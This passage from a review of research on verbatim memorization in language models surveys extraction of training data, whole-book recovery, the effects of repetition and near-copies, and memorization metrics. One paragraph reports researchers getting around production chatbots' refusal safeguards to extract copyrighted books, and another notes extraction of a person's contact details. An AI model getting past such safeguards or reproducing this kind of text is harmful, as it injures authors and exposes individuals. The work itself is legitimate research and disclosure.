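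The noisy representation hypothesis also explains memory without separate traces. According to the McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others*, it holds that people store an imperfect version of each sentence near others with similar meanings, and then have trouble telling them apart. Greta Tuckute, Thomas Clark and their colleagues collected 2,500 six-word sentences and showed about 1,000 of them to each of 500 people, who pressed a button whenever they recognized one from earlier in the experiment. The distinctiveness of a sentence's meaning best predicted whether people would recognize it. For example, "Does olive oil work for tanning?" is easy to recognize because few other sentences have a similar meaning.

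Memory for particular sentences depended on their meaning, but this doesn't necessarily contradict fuzzy-trace theory, because the participants didn't need to remember the wording. Someone who retained only the gist of a question about olive oil and tanning could still recognize it, since nothing else in the set was likely to share that gist. By adding a close paraphrase, such as "Can you tan using olive oil?", the researchers could test whether a distinctive meaning helps people remember the words or only lets them recognize the sentence without remembering its words.

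## How much text do language models store word for word?

After one reading, people remember little of a book's exact wording, and psychologists need recognition tests to detect what they do remember. Some language models can write out almost an entire novel. Researchers can therefore study a model's verbatim memory by prompting it and counting how much of its training text it reproduces, which gives a minimum for how much it has memorized.

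### The first extractions

Around 2020, many researchers assumed that large language models memorized very little. They associated memorization with overfitting, which means that a model predicts its training text much better than new text. OpenAI's GPT-2 hardly overfitted, with a loss only about 10% lower on training text than on new text.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found stored passages that this average did not reveal. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked 1,800 samples to which it gave suspiciously high probabilities, and checked them with GPT-2's developers. More than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text, including computer code, chat logs and one person's name, address, phone number and fax number. Some strings appeared in only one training document, although a document can repeat a string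 many times.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and several of the same colleagues got much more text out of other models by prompting them with the beginnings of training passages. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, could correctly continue at least 1% of the Pile, its 825-gigabyte training set. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* also reports how the amount depends on the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. The sample for these comparisons deliberately included a lot of repeated text, so the percentages are much higher than for typical text.

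Within one family of models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages that the model reproduced verbatim by 19 percentage points. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, so going from 5 copies to 50 raised it about as much as going from 50 to 500. Lengthening the prompt from 50 tokens to 450 raised the share from 33% to 65% in the largest model, but only by making stored text easier to extract.

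Larger models might complete more passages just because they are better at guessing, so the researchers also tried the prompts on GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%. *Shared Path* (2025) reports broadly the same effects of model size and prompt length in multilingual models, with some exceptions. For example, the largest mT5 model memorized less than a smaller one.

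### Whole books

These experiments used greedy decoding, so each passage either came out or didn't. But chatbots usually choose among several probable tokens, and the same prompt can produce a stored passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore used probabilistic extraction. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly:

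p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the first correct token, p₂ is the probability it gives the second correct token given the first, and so on. The calculation takes a single run of the model, so researchers don't need to generate thousands of answers and count the matches.

Even if a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Text the model has never seen falls far below this threshold. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on a novel published after its training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of the novel's roughly 62,000 test passages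 reached even a trillionth of the threshold.

They ran this test about every ten characters through 200 books, on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers used for training. For two of these books, the table shows how much of the text falls within at least one passage that a model would reproduce with the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta.

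| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
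| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. For most of the 200 books, the amount memorized was much closer to that of *Sandman Slim* than to that of *Harry Potter*. An author can therefore learn almost nothing from the average about whether a model contains her book.

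How much text is memorized depends as much on the model as on the book. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, covered about 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of the same size. Longer prompts also increased coverage. Extending them from 50 tokens to 800 raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Coverage then began to level off, and parts of several other books could not be extracted however long the prompt was.

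Every coverage test begins with 50 correct tokens, so high coverage doesn't show that a model can recite a book from start to finish. In a separate experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case, not typical of the other books they tested.

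The main tests also required an exact match, so they can miss passages that a model reproduces almost word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for a model called OLMo 2 32B. Some passages with no measurable chance of being reproduced exactly had a chance above 85% of being reproduced with small differences.

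Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered long passages from four such models in August and September 2025, sometimes only after getting around the safeguards. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. Their best attempts at *Harry Potter* recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

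Those figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which is weak evidence about what its weights contain. Most attempts with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones. Commercial models seem to store much the same material, since Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models from three companies had memorized the same parts of the same books.

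### What repetition does

The effect of repetition is hard to isolate in ordinary training data. A software license, for example, appears in thousands of places, but its formulaic wording might also make it easier to memorize. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting texts in the training data and deciding at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts included book passages, short biographies and test questions. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, of which the planted texts made up less than a tenth of a percent.

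More copies led to more memorization, and the larger models needed fewer of them. This experiment confirms what the 2022 study had found by observation. But the same number of copies had less effect in the larger collection, so Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to everything else. The copies were also farther apart in the larger collection, which gave the model more time to forget one before training on the next.

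Further experiments with the smaller model support the idea that forgetting plays a part. The finished model had not memorized the planted text when it appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorized more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training.

The experiments also show that the answer depends heavily on the test, and that a text can leave a trace in the weights well before the model can recite it. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss that one of the 8-billion-weight models gave it, but exact reproduction improved only at 16 copies. After 16 copies of the biographies, the model could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt supplied the rest of the text, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

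Differences between model families are larger than any in *Hubble*. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) applied the 32-token test to 20 open models from six families. Memorization again rose with model size within families, but rates differed between families by as much as a factor of 100, from nearly 10% for StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, to a small fraction of 1% for the first OLMo models. Pythia and StarCoder models often produced the same continuation from half of the 32-token prompt or less.

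A more capable model does not necessarily memorize a larger share of its training data. OLMo 3, the newest family in the comparison, had a lower memorization rate than OLMo 2 at the same model sizes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger training collection, which fits the results from *Hubble*. But the rates were close and the collection was larger, so OLMo 3 still memorized more sequences in total.

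Much of what these models memorize is highly structured text, such as code and mathematics. In Pythia 12B, such text made up 74% of the memorized sequences, while ordinary writing made up less than 9%. The share of ordinary writing tends to grow with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models understand language better, which helps them memorize it. A simpler possible explanation is that small models have already memorized most of the easy, structured text, so anything more that larger models memorize has to come from other kinds of text.

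### Copies that are not exact

Studies that count only exact copies miss much of the repetition. A news agency's story may appear on a hundred websites, with a different headline or a few edited sentences on each. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) looked for near-copies in the Pile, the text collection used for many of the earlier results on repetition. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences they examined also had at least one near-copy with at most four tokens changed. For 10% of them, there were as many near-copies as exact copies, so a passage listed as having 20 copies might have had 40.

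How much this matters depends on whether near-copies help a model memorize the original. To test this, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and added them, along with altered versions, to the further training of four small models. They then measured how reliably each model's probabilities revealed which passages it had trained on, and expressed the effect of a near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

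A version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced added about 0.6 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, so two such versions added more than one additional exact copy. A version with half its tokens replaced still added between 0.13 and 0.19 times as much. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens lowered the figure only to 0.83, but putting just 10% of the pairs of tokens in the wrong order lowered it to about 0.53.

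Near-copies usually share both wording and meaning with the original, and either might cause the effect. To separate the two, Shilov and colleagues replaced 10 tokens with either random tokens or ones that made sense in context. Near-copies with sensible replacements were worth 0.65 and those with random ones 0.54, so preserving the meaning helped a little. But near-copies with 15 sensible replacements were worth only 0.52. Replacing five more tokens therefore reduced the value slightly more than making the 10 replacements random.

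Paraphrases written by three language models contributed 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token strings with the original contributed the most, but even they contributed less than a version with 15 random replacements, which scored 0.43. In the example about Maria, "Maria left the milk on the violin overnight" would therefore do more to fix the original wording in a model than "Maria forgot to refrigerate the milk, and it spoiled".

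*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), an Imperial College article about this research, reports that "partially modified or reworded" text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. This is roughly right for light edits but wrong for paraphrases.

Wei and colleagues found that paraphrases can help a model recall facts. They trained models on many different paraphrases of the same biographies instead of exact copies. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone than the one trained on identical text. Together, the two studies suggest that repeating the same wording strengthens memory for that wording, while varying it makes the facts easier to retrieve. The evidence is limited because the studies used different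 models and tests, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

Near-copies also make it harder for developers to prevent memorization. Developers often delete repeated strings of 50 or more tokens from the training data, but a passage with a change every 40 tokens contains no such string. Shilov and colleagues looked for near-copies of 100 sequences in SlimPajama, a public collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Each sequence appeared about 1,000 times and had, on average, another 4,000 or so near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some near-copies came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which use the same template with a different name and a few different facts. Deleting 50-token repeats would still have left about 2,500 copies of each sequence within 20 edits. These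 sequences were repeated unusually often, so the figures don't describe typical text, but the collection contains more than 700,000 sequences that appear at least 1,000 times.

### A small share of the training data

The tests fail to recover most training text. The best average figures for large general collections are around 1%: at least 1% of the Pile from GPT-J, about 0.6% of Books3 from Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.4% of Wikipedia text from OLMo 2 32B, or 2.6% with small differences allowed. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Even so, 1% of the Pile is about 8 gigabytes, as much text as thousands of novels, although much of it will be repeated passages.

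Most passages appear only once or a few times in the training data, and one would expect models to memorize the exceptions. Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma all stored the same two passages of *Beloved*, both containing famous quotations that appear all over the internet. Microsoft's Phi 4 provides even better evidence, because its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce only a few widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention.

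Famous texts might also be easier to memorize because the training data contain reviews, summaries and discussions of them. Wei and colleagues tested this by planting passages from popular and unpopular books in the training data the same number of times. The 1-billion-weight model memorized both equally well, and the 8-billion-weight models memorized the popular ones only slightly better. At least in models of these sizes, fame seems to matter mainly because people copy famous texts so often.

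The number of copies of a text in the training data doesn't fully explain whether a model memorizes it. Chen and colleagues found that models had memorized some sequences of fairly rare tokens but not some sequences of common ones. One model stored half of *The Alchemist* while others of the same size stored about a twentieth, and the book's popularity can't explain that difference. Developers' choices about which texts to include, how often to repeat them and when to show them to the model probably account for some of it.

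## How can stored text be told from text a model could predict anyway?

A model that correctly completes "2 to the power 100 is" may have worked out the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376, or stored it from a web page. Exact extraction, the test behind most figures for memorized text, can't distinguish these cases because the output is the same. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a measure of memorization must leave out whatever a model could produce through general ability. Several research teams have proposed ways to do this, which differ mainly in their baseline, the estimate of how well a model could have predicted a text without storing it.

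### Matches that don't come from memory

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model can reproduce text deleted from its training data. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on web text and collected every 50-token document opening whose second half a model could produce from the first half. This gave about 152,000 sequences for the 1.6-billion-weight model. They deleted every exact copy of the sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the sequences word for word.

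Most of these completions probably still came from memory. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for close matches to a few of the sequences and found near-copies every time. When they deleted every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a sequence, models trained on the remaining data completed only about 1% of the sequences, and these tended to be simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. That figure may understate how much a model can predict, because the filter also removes much of the text a model could learn patterns from.

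Another experiment used passages published after the models' training and 2,000 corrupted versions of each, made, for example, by replacing half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on the corrupted versions of a social media post, a model with only 500 million weights could complete the original exactly. A search of the training data for long matching strings would have found nothing. Whether a model has trained on a text can therefore depend on what counts as a match.

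Cooper and colleagues estimate how much text a model could predict without having stored it by testing the model on comparable text it has never seen. They gave the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. It produced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the old passages and only one of the new ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.

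Their calibrated memorization rate is the difference between two proportions:

M = G − F

G is the share of training passages whose probability exceeds a threshold, and F is the same share for comparable new passages. With thresholds that only about 0.1% of new passages would pass, the calibrated rate was 2.6% for 50-token continuations and 1.1% for 10-token ones. The 10-token test produces many more matches but less evidence of memorization.

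The same reasoning can reveal memorized text that nobody could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the baseline. For example, they compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which appeared after Llama 3.1's training. They removed the new book's quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and set the threshold at the highest probability the model gave any remaining 50-token passage. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for different books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

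By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it was likely to reproduce only 12.3% word for word within 100,000 attempts. Producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. A cutoff of one success in 1,000 attempts therefore misses most of the text the model memorized from this book.

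Telling stored text from predictable text requires a fair comparison. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so researchers would have to compare the existing ones with other writers' mysteries. Even a newer book by the same author is a weak baseline, because its single most predictable passage sets the threshold. The comparison is easier for arithmetic: if a model can also work out obscure powers, such as 37 to the power 19, its answer for 2 to the power 100 is not evidence that it stored that answer.

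### Training with and without the text

A more direct method is to train models both with and without a text and see what difference the text makes. Zhang, Jagielski and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), x in S] − E[M(A(S′), x), x not in S′]

One test is to train many models on different collections of text and compare those that trained on a particular text with those that didn't. The text's score is the average share of its tokens that the first group predicts correctly minus the average share for the second group, taken over many collections and training runs. If models that trained on the text get 90% of its tokens right and the others get 30%, the score is 0.6. If the text gives the value of 2 to the power 100, models that can compute it get the answer right whether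 or not they trained on the text, so the score is close to zero.

Training a separate set of models for every text would take too much computation. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models for each of three collections, each model on a random quarter of about 2 million texts. Each text was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the same models could be used to score every text. A page of greyhound racing results scored 0.63, a news report about a crackdown on protesters 0.15, and an automatically generated article about stock options 0.04. The racing results contain names and numbers that can't be predicted from the rest of the collection, while the stock options article follows a template that many others share.

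The idea comes partly from psychology. Zhang and colleagues compare rare information from a single document to episodic memory (memory for particular events), and common information from many documents to semantic memory (general knowledge). But the number of documents containing something is a poor guide to whether a model has learned it as knowledge or as wording. A software license can score near zero even if the model recites it perfectly, because removing one copy from the training data leaves thousands of others. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-copies, scores tended to fall as the number of near-copies rose (correlation −0.39).

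This method suits Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which was to find rare details that a model picked up from one document. It would work well for measuring what a model learned from a patient's record, but it would be a poor test of whether the model contains *Harry Potter*. Researchers could remove every copy of a text at once, but the results from Liu and colleagues show how hard it is to find them all.

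The method also measures a training procedure rather than a particular finished model, so nobody can apply it directly to a released model. Zhang and colleagues' models had only about 112 million weights and went through their data 60 times, far more than usual, so their scores are a poor guide to the amount that larger models memorize. Wei and colleagues use similar logic at a larger scale by planting texts in the training data and using texts randomly assigned to appear zero times as the baseline.

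### Comparing a continuation with how common it is

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs no retraining. Their example is the prompt "The murder was committed by". If a model continues it with "John Doe", that may be because the name is a common placeholder, even if the whole sentence appears in the training data. Their test therefore compares the probability of a continuation s after its own prefix p with its probability after other prefixes. The model has memorized the sequence if

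P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the continuation to be likely enough to extract. The second compares that likelihood with P(s), the continuation's average probability after 5,000 random passages from the training data. The ratio was only 2.9 for "a tributary to Saginaw Bay", but 3,358 for "misguided members of the Autonomie Club", a phrase that hardly appears on the web.

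Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to training passages of Llama and OPT, two families of open models from Meta. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The proportion was highest for names four tokens long. This is consistent with how often OLMo 2 predicted short continuations of articles it had never seen. But in a set of 100-token sequences that each appeared exactly once in the training data, about 40% also failed. The researchers attribute such failures to common phrases and near-copies. If near-copies are responsible, the model may have stored the wording from them, so failing the test doesn't rule out memory.

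Tiwari and colleagues checked their ratio against counterfactual memorization by retraining a small model 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The two measures correlated at 0.71, which supports using the ratio to rank passages but is too weak for it to replace counterfactual memorization.

A more serious problem is that random prefixes measure only how common a continuation is, not how easily a model could infer it. A model will almost never write the 31 digits of 2 to the power 100 after a random passage. If it works them out when asked, the ratio will be enormous and the test will count the answer as memorized. The same applies to the next line of an unusual numbered list. Tiwari and colleagues reduce this problem by setting n at the average ratio for continuations they consider easy to predict, but some easy continuations will still exceed the average. The test has no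 fixed false-positive rate, so the range of 55% to 90% is only rough evidence that exact matches overstate memorization and doesn't estimate by how much.

### Counting memorization in bits

Morris and colleagues measure memory by how much a model helps to compress a text. A model that gives a text a probability of p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so more predictable text takes up less space. Their baseline is a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language. They call the extra saving from the model under test *unintended memorization*:

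mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here θ is the reference model and θ̂ is the trained model. H(x | θ) is the number of bits needed to encode the text with the reference model alone, and H(x | θ, θ̂) is the number needed with both models. In practice, the researchers calculate H(x | θ, θ̂) from whichever model gives the text the higher probability. If a passage takes 100 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. If the trained model does no better than the reference, the result is zero.

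How much a trained model appears to have memorized depends on the reference model it is compared with. For example, a reference model that can calculate 2 to the power 100 needs hardly any bits to encode the answer, so a trained model that also gets it right has memorized nothing. But if the reference model has to guess each of the 31 digits, it needs about 103 bits, and a trained model that calculates the answer would appear to have memorized nearly all of those bits.

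To avoid this problem, Morris and colleagues first trained models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704, which gives the researchers an exact baseline. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can encode them in fewer bits only by storing them. The researchers trained models with between about 100,000 and 20 million weights on collections of different sizes and calculated how many bits each model saved relative to this baseline.

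Large enough models stored small collections completely. As the collections grew, the total stored rose until it reached a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of weights. One model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates the ceiling at about 3.6 bits per weight across the models, and a later version of the paper keeps that estimate. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, since training might not find the best way to store the strings.

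For a model with 8 billion weights, the arithmetic is simple:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model, a version of Llama 3, at 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. The model could therefore hold only about a two-thousandth of that data. The 7-terabyte figure seems low, because 15 trillion tokens of about four characters each would take up around 60 terabytes uncompressed. With either figure, the model can hold at most a tiny fraction of its training text word for word. The calculation assumes that a result from models with at most 20 million weights also holds for one 400 times larger.

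The estimate also doesn't show whether a model has stored any particular text. Even without compression, 3.6 gigabytes is enough room for several thousand novels. The estimate is consistent with the finding that GPT-J can complete passages amounting to about 8 gigabytes of its training data. It implies that GPT-J's 6 billion weights hold only 2.7 gigabytes, but a model needs to store a repeated passage only once, and it needs no space for the parts it can predict.

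Ordinary text is harder to interpret than random strings because nobody knows how predictable a sentence is. Morris and colleagues used larger models, or models of the same size trained on more data, as references. The more of a text the reference can predict, the less counts as memorization. But these references had also trained on the texts in question, so if a reference has stored a passage, the formula counts that passage as general knowledge.

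Morris and colleagues also measured exact extraction on carefully deduplicated web text. Models trained on small collections could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, but those trained on large enough collections completed training passages no more often than new ones. The researchers conclude that all successful extraction with these larger collections came from generalization, and they think models start to generalize only once their capacity is full.

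Cooper and colleagues dispute this use of the evidence because the supposedly new passages may have near-copies in the training data, and because the failure of one extraction test doesn't show that another would fail. They found matches for 0.74% of Wikipedia training passages and almost none of the new ones, which suggests that memorization remains detectable in a much larger model trained on real data. There are also exceptions to Morris and colleagues' average. One of their small models could reproduce a whole Japanese passage from a single token, even though most of its training text was English and the passage had no duplicates. But the model had gone through its training data many times, so this wasn't memory from a single exposure.

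### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Prashanth and colleagues take a different approach and sort exact matches by their likely cause. They borrow their categories from the way people talk about human memory. Someone may recite a prayer after hearing it many times, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, or recollect a phrase heard only once. For Pythia models, they define the categories with simple rules:

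| Category | Rule for a passage that the model reproduces exactly |
|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data |
| Reconstruction | Fewer copies, but a short repeating sequence or a counting pattern |
| Recollection | Everything else |

Recitation accounts for most memorized passages at every model size. Recollection grows fastest, from 4.5% of them in the model with 70 million weights to 11.3% in the one with 12 billion. Reconstruction hardly increases, which suggests that even small models can continue simple patterns.

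Prashanth and colleagues also tried to predict which passages a model would memorize from properties such as how rare their tokens are. Using a separate formula for each of the three categories predicted memorization better than using a single formula, or dividing the passages in a way selected by a computer search. This is evidence that different properties matter in each category, but not that the model produces the text in different ways.

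Recollection is the least convincing category because it contains whatever the other rules miss. Many of its examples are legal or religious texts, which probably exist in many slightly different versions. A Bible verse with two exact copies may have hundreds of near-copies in other translations, so a model that reproduces it may have trained on similar text far more often than the number of exact copies indicates.

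*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2026) tested whether the categories match differences inside the models. When a model processes a token, it calculates attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. For a 64-token passage, these weights form grids of 64 by 64 numbers, which can be treated as images. The researchers trained image-recognition networks to identify a passage's category from its grids. If the categories involve different mechanisms, the networks should be able to tell the categories apart.

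Dentan and colleagues found that a network could not sort passages well into Prashanth and colleagues' three categories plus a fourth for passages the model hadn't memorized. They scored each category by F1, which combines the share of its members that the network finds with how often the network is right when it assigns that label. The lowest score was 64.7%, for recollection. They then compared dozens of other schemes, and the best had only three categories: *guess*, *recall* and *non-memorized*. Its lowest score was 89.0%. Fewer categories make the task easier, but after adjusting for chance, the lowest scores are still about 84% for the new scheme and 53% for the old one.

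A passage counts as a guess if it follows a simple pattern or if its continuation largely overlaps with the prompt. Every other exact match counts as recall, however many copies the training data contain. For example, a list of software components whose names all begin with the same long file path counts as a guess because most of it can be copied from the preceding lines. Prashanth and colleagues classify the same list as recollection because it has only five copies.

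Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorization from a few exposures may be an illusion, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that such memorization has no distinctive attention pattern. Similar retrieval doesn't reveal how many exposures a model needed, just as an actor may recite a speech the same way whether he learned it in two readings or fifty. Their analysis also covers only Pythia models and leaves out the feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer.

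The new categories score high partly because of how the researchers defined them. Copying from the prompt leaves visible diagonal lines in the grids, so a category based on overlap with the prompt is easy to recognize. But most of the improvement came from combining recitation with recollection. When Dentan and colleagues made only that change and kept the original definition of reconstruction, the lowest score was already 87.7%. There is therefore good support for distinguishing between continuing a visible pattern and retrieving stored text, but little for separating recitation from recollection. The new scheme also still misses some predictions. A model that calculated the digits of 2 to the power 100 would be credited with recall, because the digits don't overlap with the question.

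### Guessing in people and prediction in models

Psychologists make a similar correction when they test people. In conjoint recognition, they use unrelated words to estimate guessing, much as Cooper and colleagues use Wikipedia articles a model has never seen. Kuhbandner's experiment with the book about the brain is closer to counterfactual memorization, because the students who read one version of a sentence provided a baseline for those who read the other.

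In both fields, the results depend on the baseline. If a reference model is bad at arithmetic, Morris and colleagues' formula counts some calculation as memorization. Similarly, Stahl and Klauer's formula can count gist memory as verbatim memory if its assumption about guessing is wrong. A percentage of memorized text or an estimate of verbatim memory means little unless researchers also report the baseline they subtracted.

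Counterfactual and unintended memorization isolate what a model learned from a particular text and could not have learned elsewhere, but they don't separate memory for the wording from memory for the gist, as conjoint recognition tries to do. If a model has learned where Maria left the milk but not the wording of the sentence, it will still give "counter" a higher probability at that point in the sentence, and both scores will rise.

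Zhang and colleagues suggest separating the two by measuring how much training on one text improves a model's predictions for a paraphrase of it. They had already measured such effects between news articles and found the strongest between nearly identical ones. But their models were small, and they expected that more capable ones might show strong effects between texts that share a meaning but no wording.

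## When does a model generalize instead of storing?

Researchers disagree about whether language models first memorize particular texts or learn general patterns. Morris and colleagues argue that models store texts until they run out of capacity and only then turn to general patterns. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports that general patterns come first. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) finds that models do much of both early in training. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues compare finished models trained on different amounts of text, while the other two studies follow single models through training.

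### Storing until the weights are full

After using random strings to measure how much models could store, Morris and colleagues trained models on collections of web text of different sizes. Models trained on small collections stored those texts and predicted new ones badly. Loss on new text began to fall only when the collection was larger than the model could store. This happened at roughly 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, depending on the model's size.

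A model may start to generalize when it can't store every text separately and has to share information between them, an explanation that Morris and colleagues mention. For example, a model with 6.9 million weights can store about 25 million bits. That is about 4 bits per token for 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, but only 0.4 bits per token for ten times as much text, far too little to record the wording. A rule such as "adjectives usually come before nouns" takes up space only once and helps with thousands of sentences.

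They connect their result to double descent. In the traditional view, a growing model's error on new cases falls while it picks up real structure, then rises as it overfits. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes how the error can fall a second time as the model grows further. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models for longer instead of making them larger. The error peaks around the point where a model can only just fit its training data. Adding data moves this peak toward larger models, so more data can make a particular model worse. In OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, for example, translation models of intermediate size made more errors after training on 4.5 times as many examples.

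Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data and found the peak where the data roughly matched the model's capacity. Large language models rarely come near that point. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggests that common training practices, such as stopping early, may prevent it. Another likely reason is that developers train these models on hundreds or thousands of times more text than the weights could hold.

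Morris and colleagues also write that "grokking" begins once a model's capacity is full, which can mislead. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small model on half of the possible division problems modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The model got nearly all of these problems right within 1,000 training steps but needed almost a million steps to do as well on the other half. Grokking in this sense is a late improvement in one model while its training data stay the same. Morris and colleagues instead compare models trained on different amounts of text, so their result doesn't show that any single model fills up and then starts to generalize.

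### Rules first, storage later

Wang and colleagues followed small models through training on an artificial language. It has 60 words in six categories of ten, called A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence contains one word from each of A to E, in that order, with a U word at either the beginning or the end. The models trained on 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, each with every U word in both positions, which makes a million sentences. The researchers tested them on combinations that weren't in the training data.

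Because the language is artificial, they could calculate exactly how well a model should predict a sentence from the grammar alone. A model that knows nothing has to choose among 60 words at each of six positions:

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

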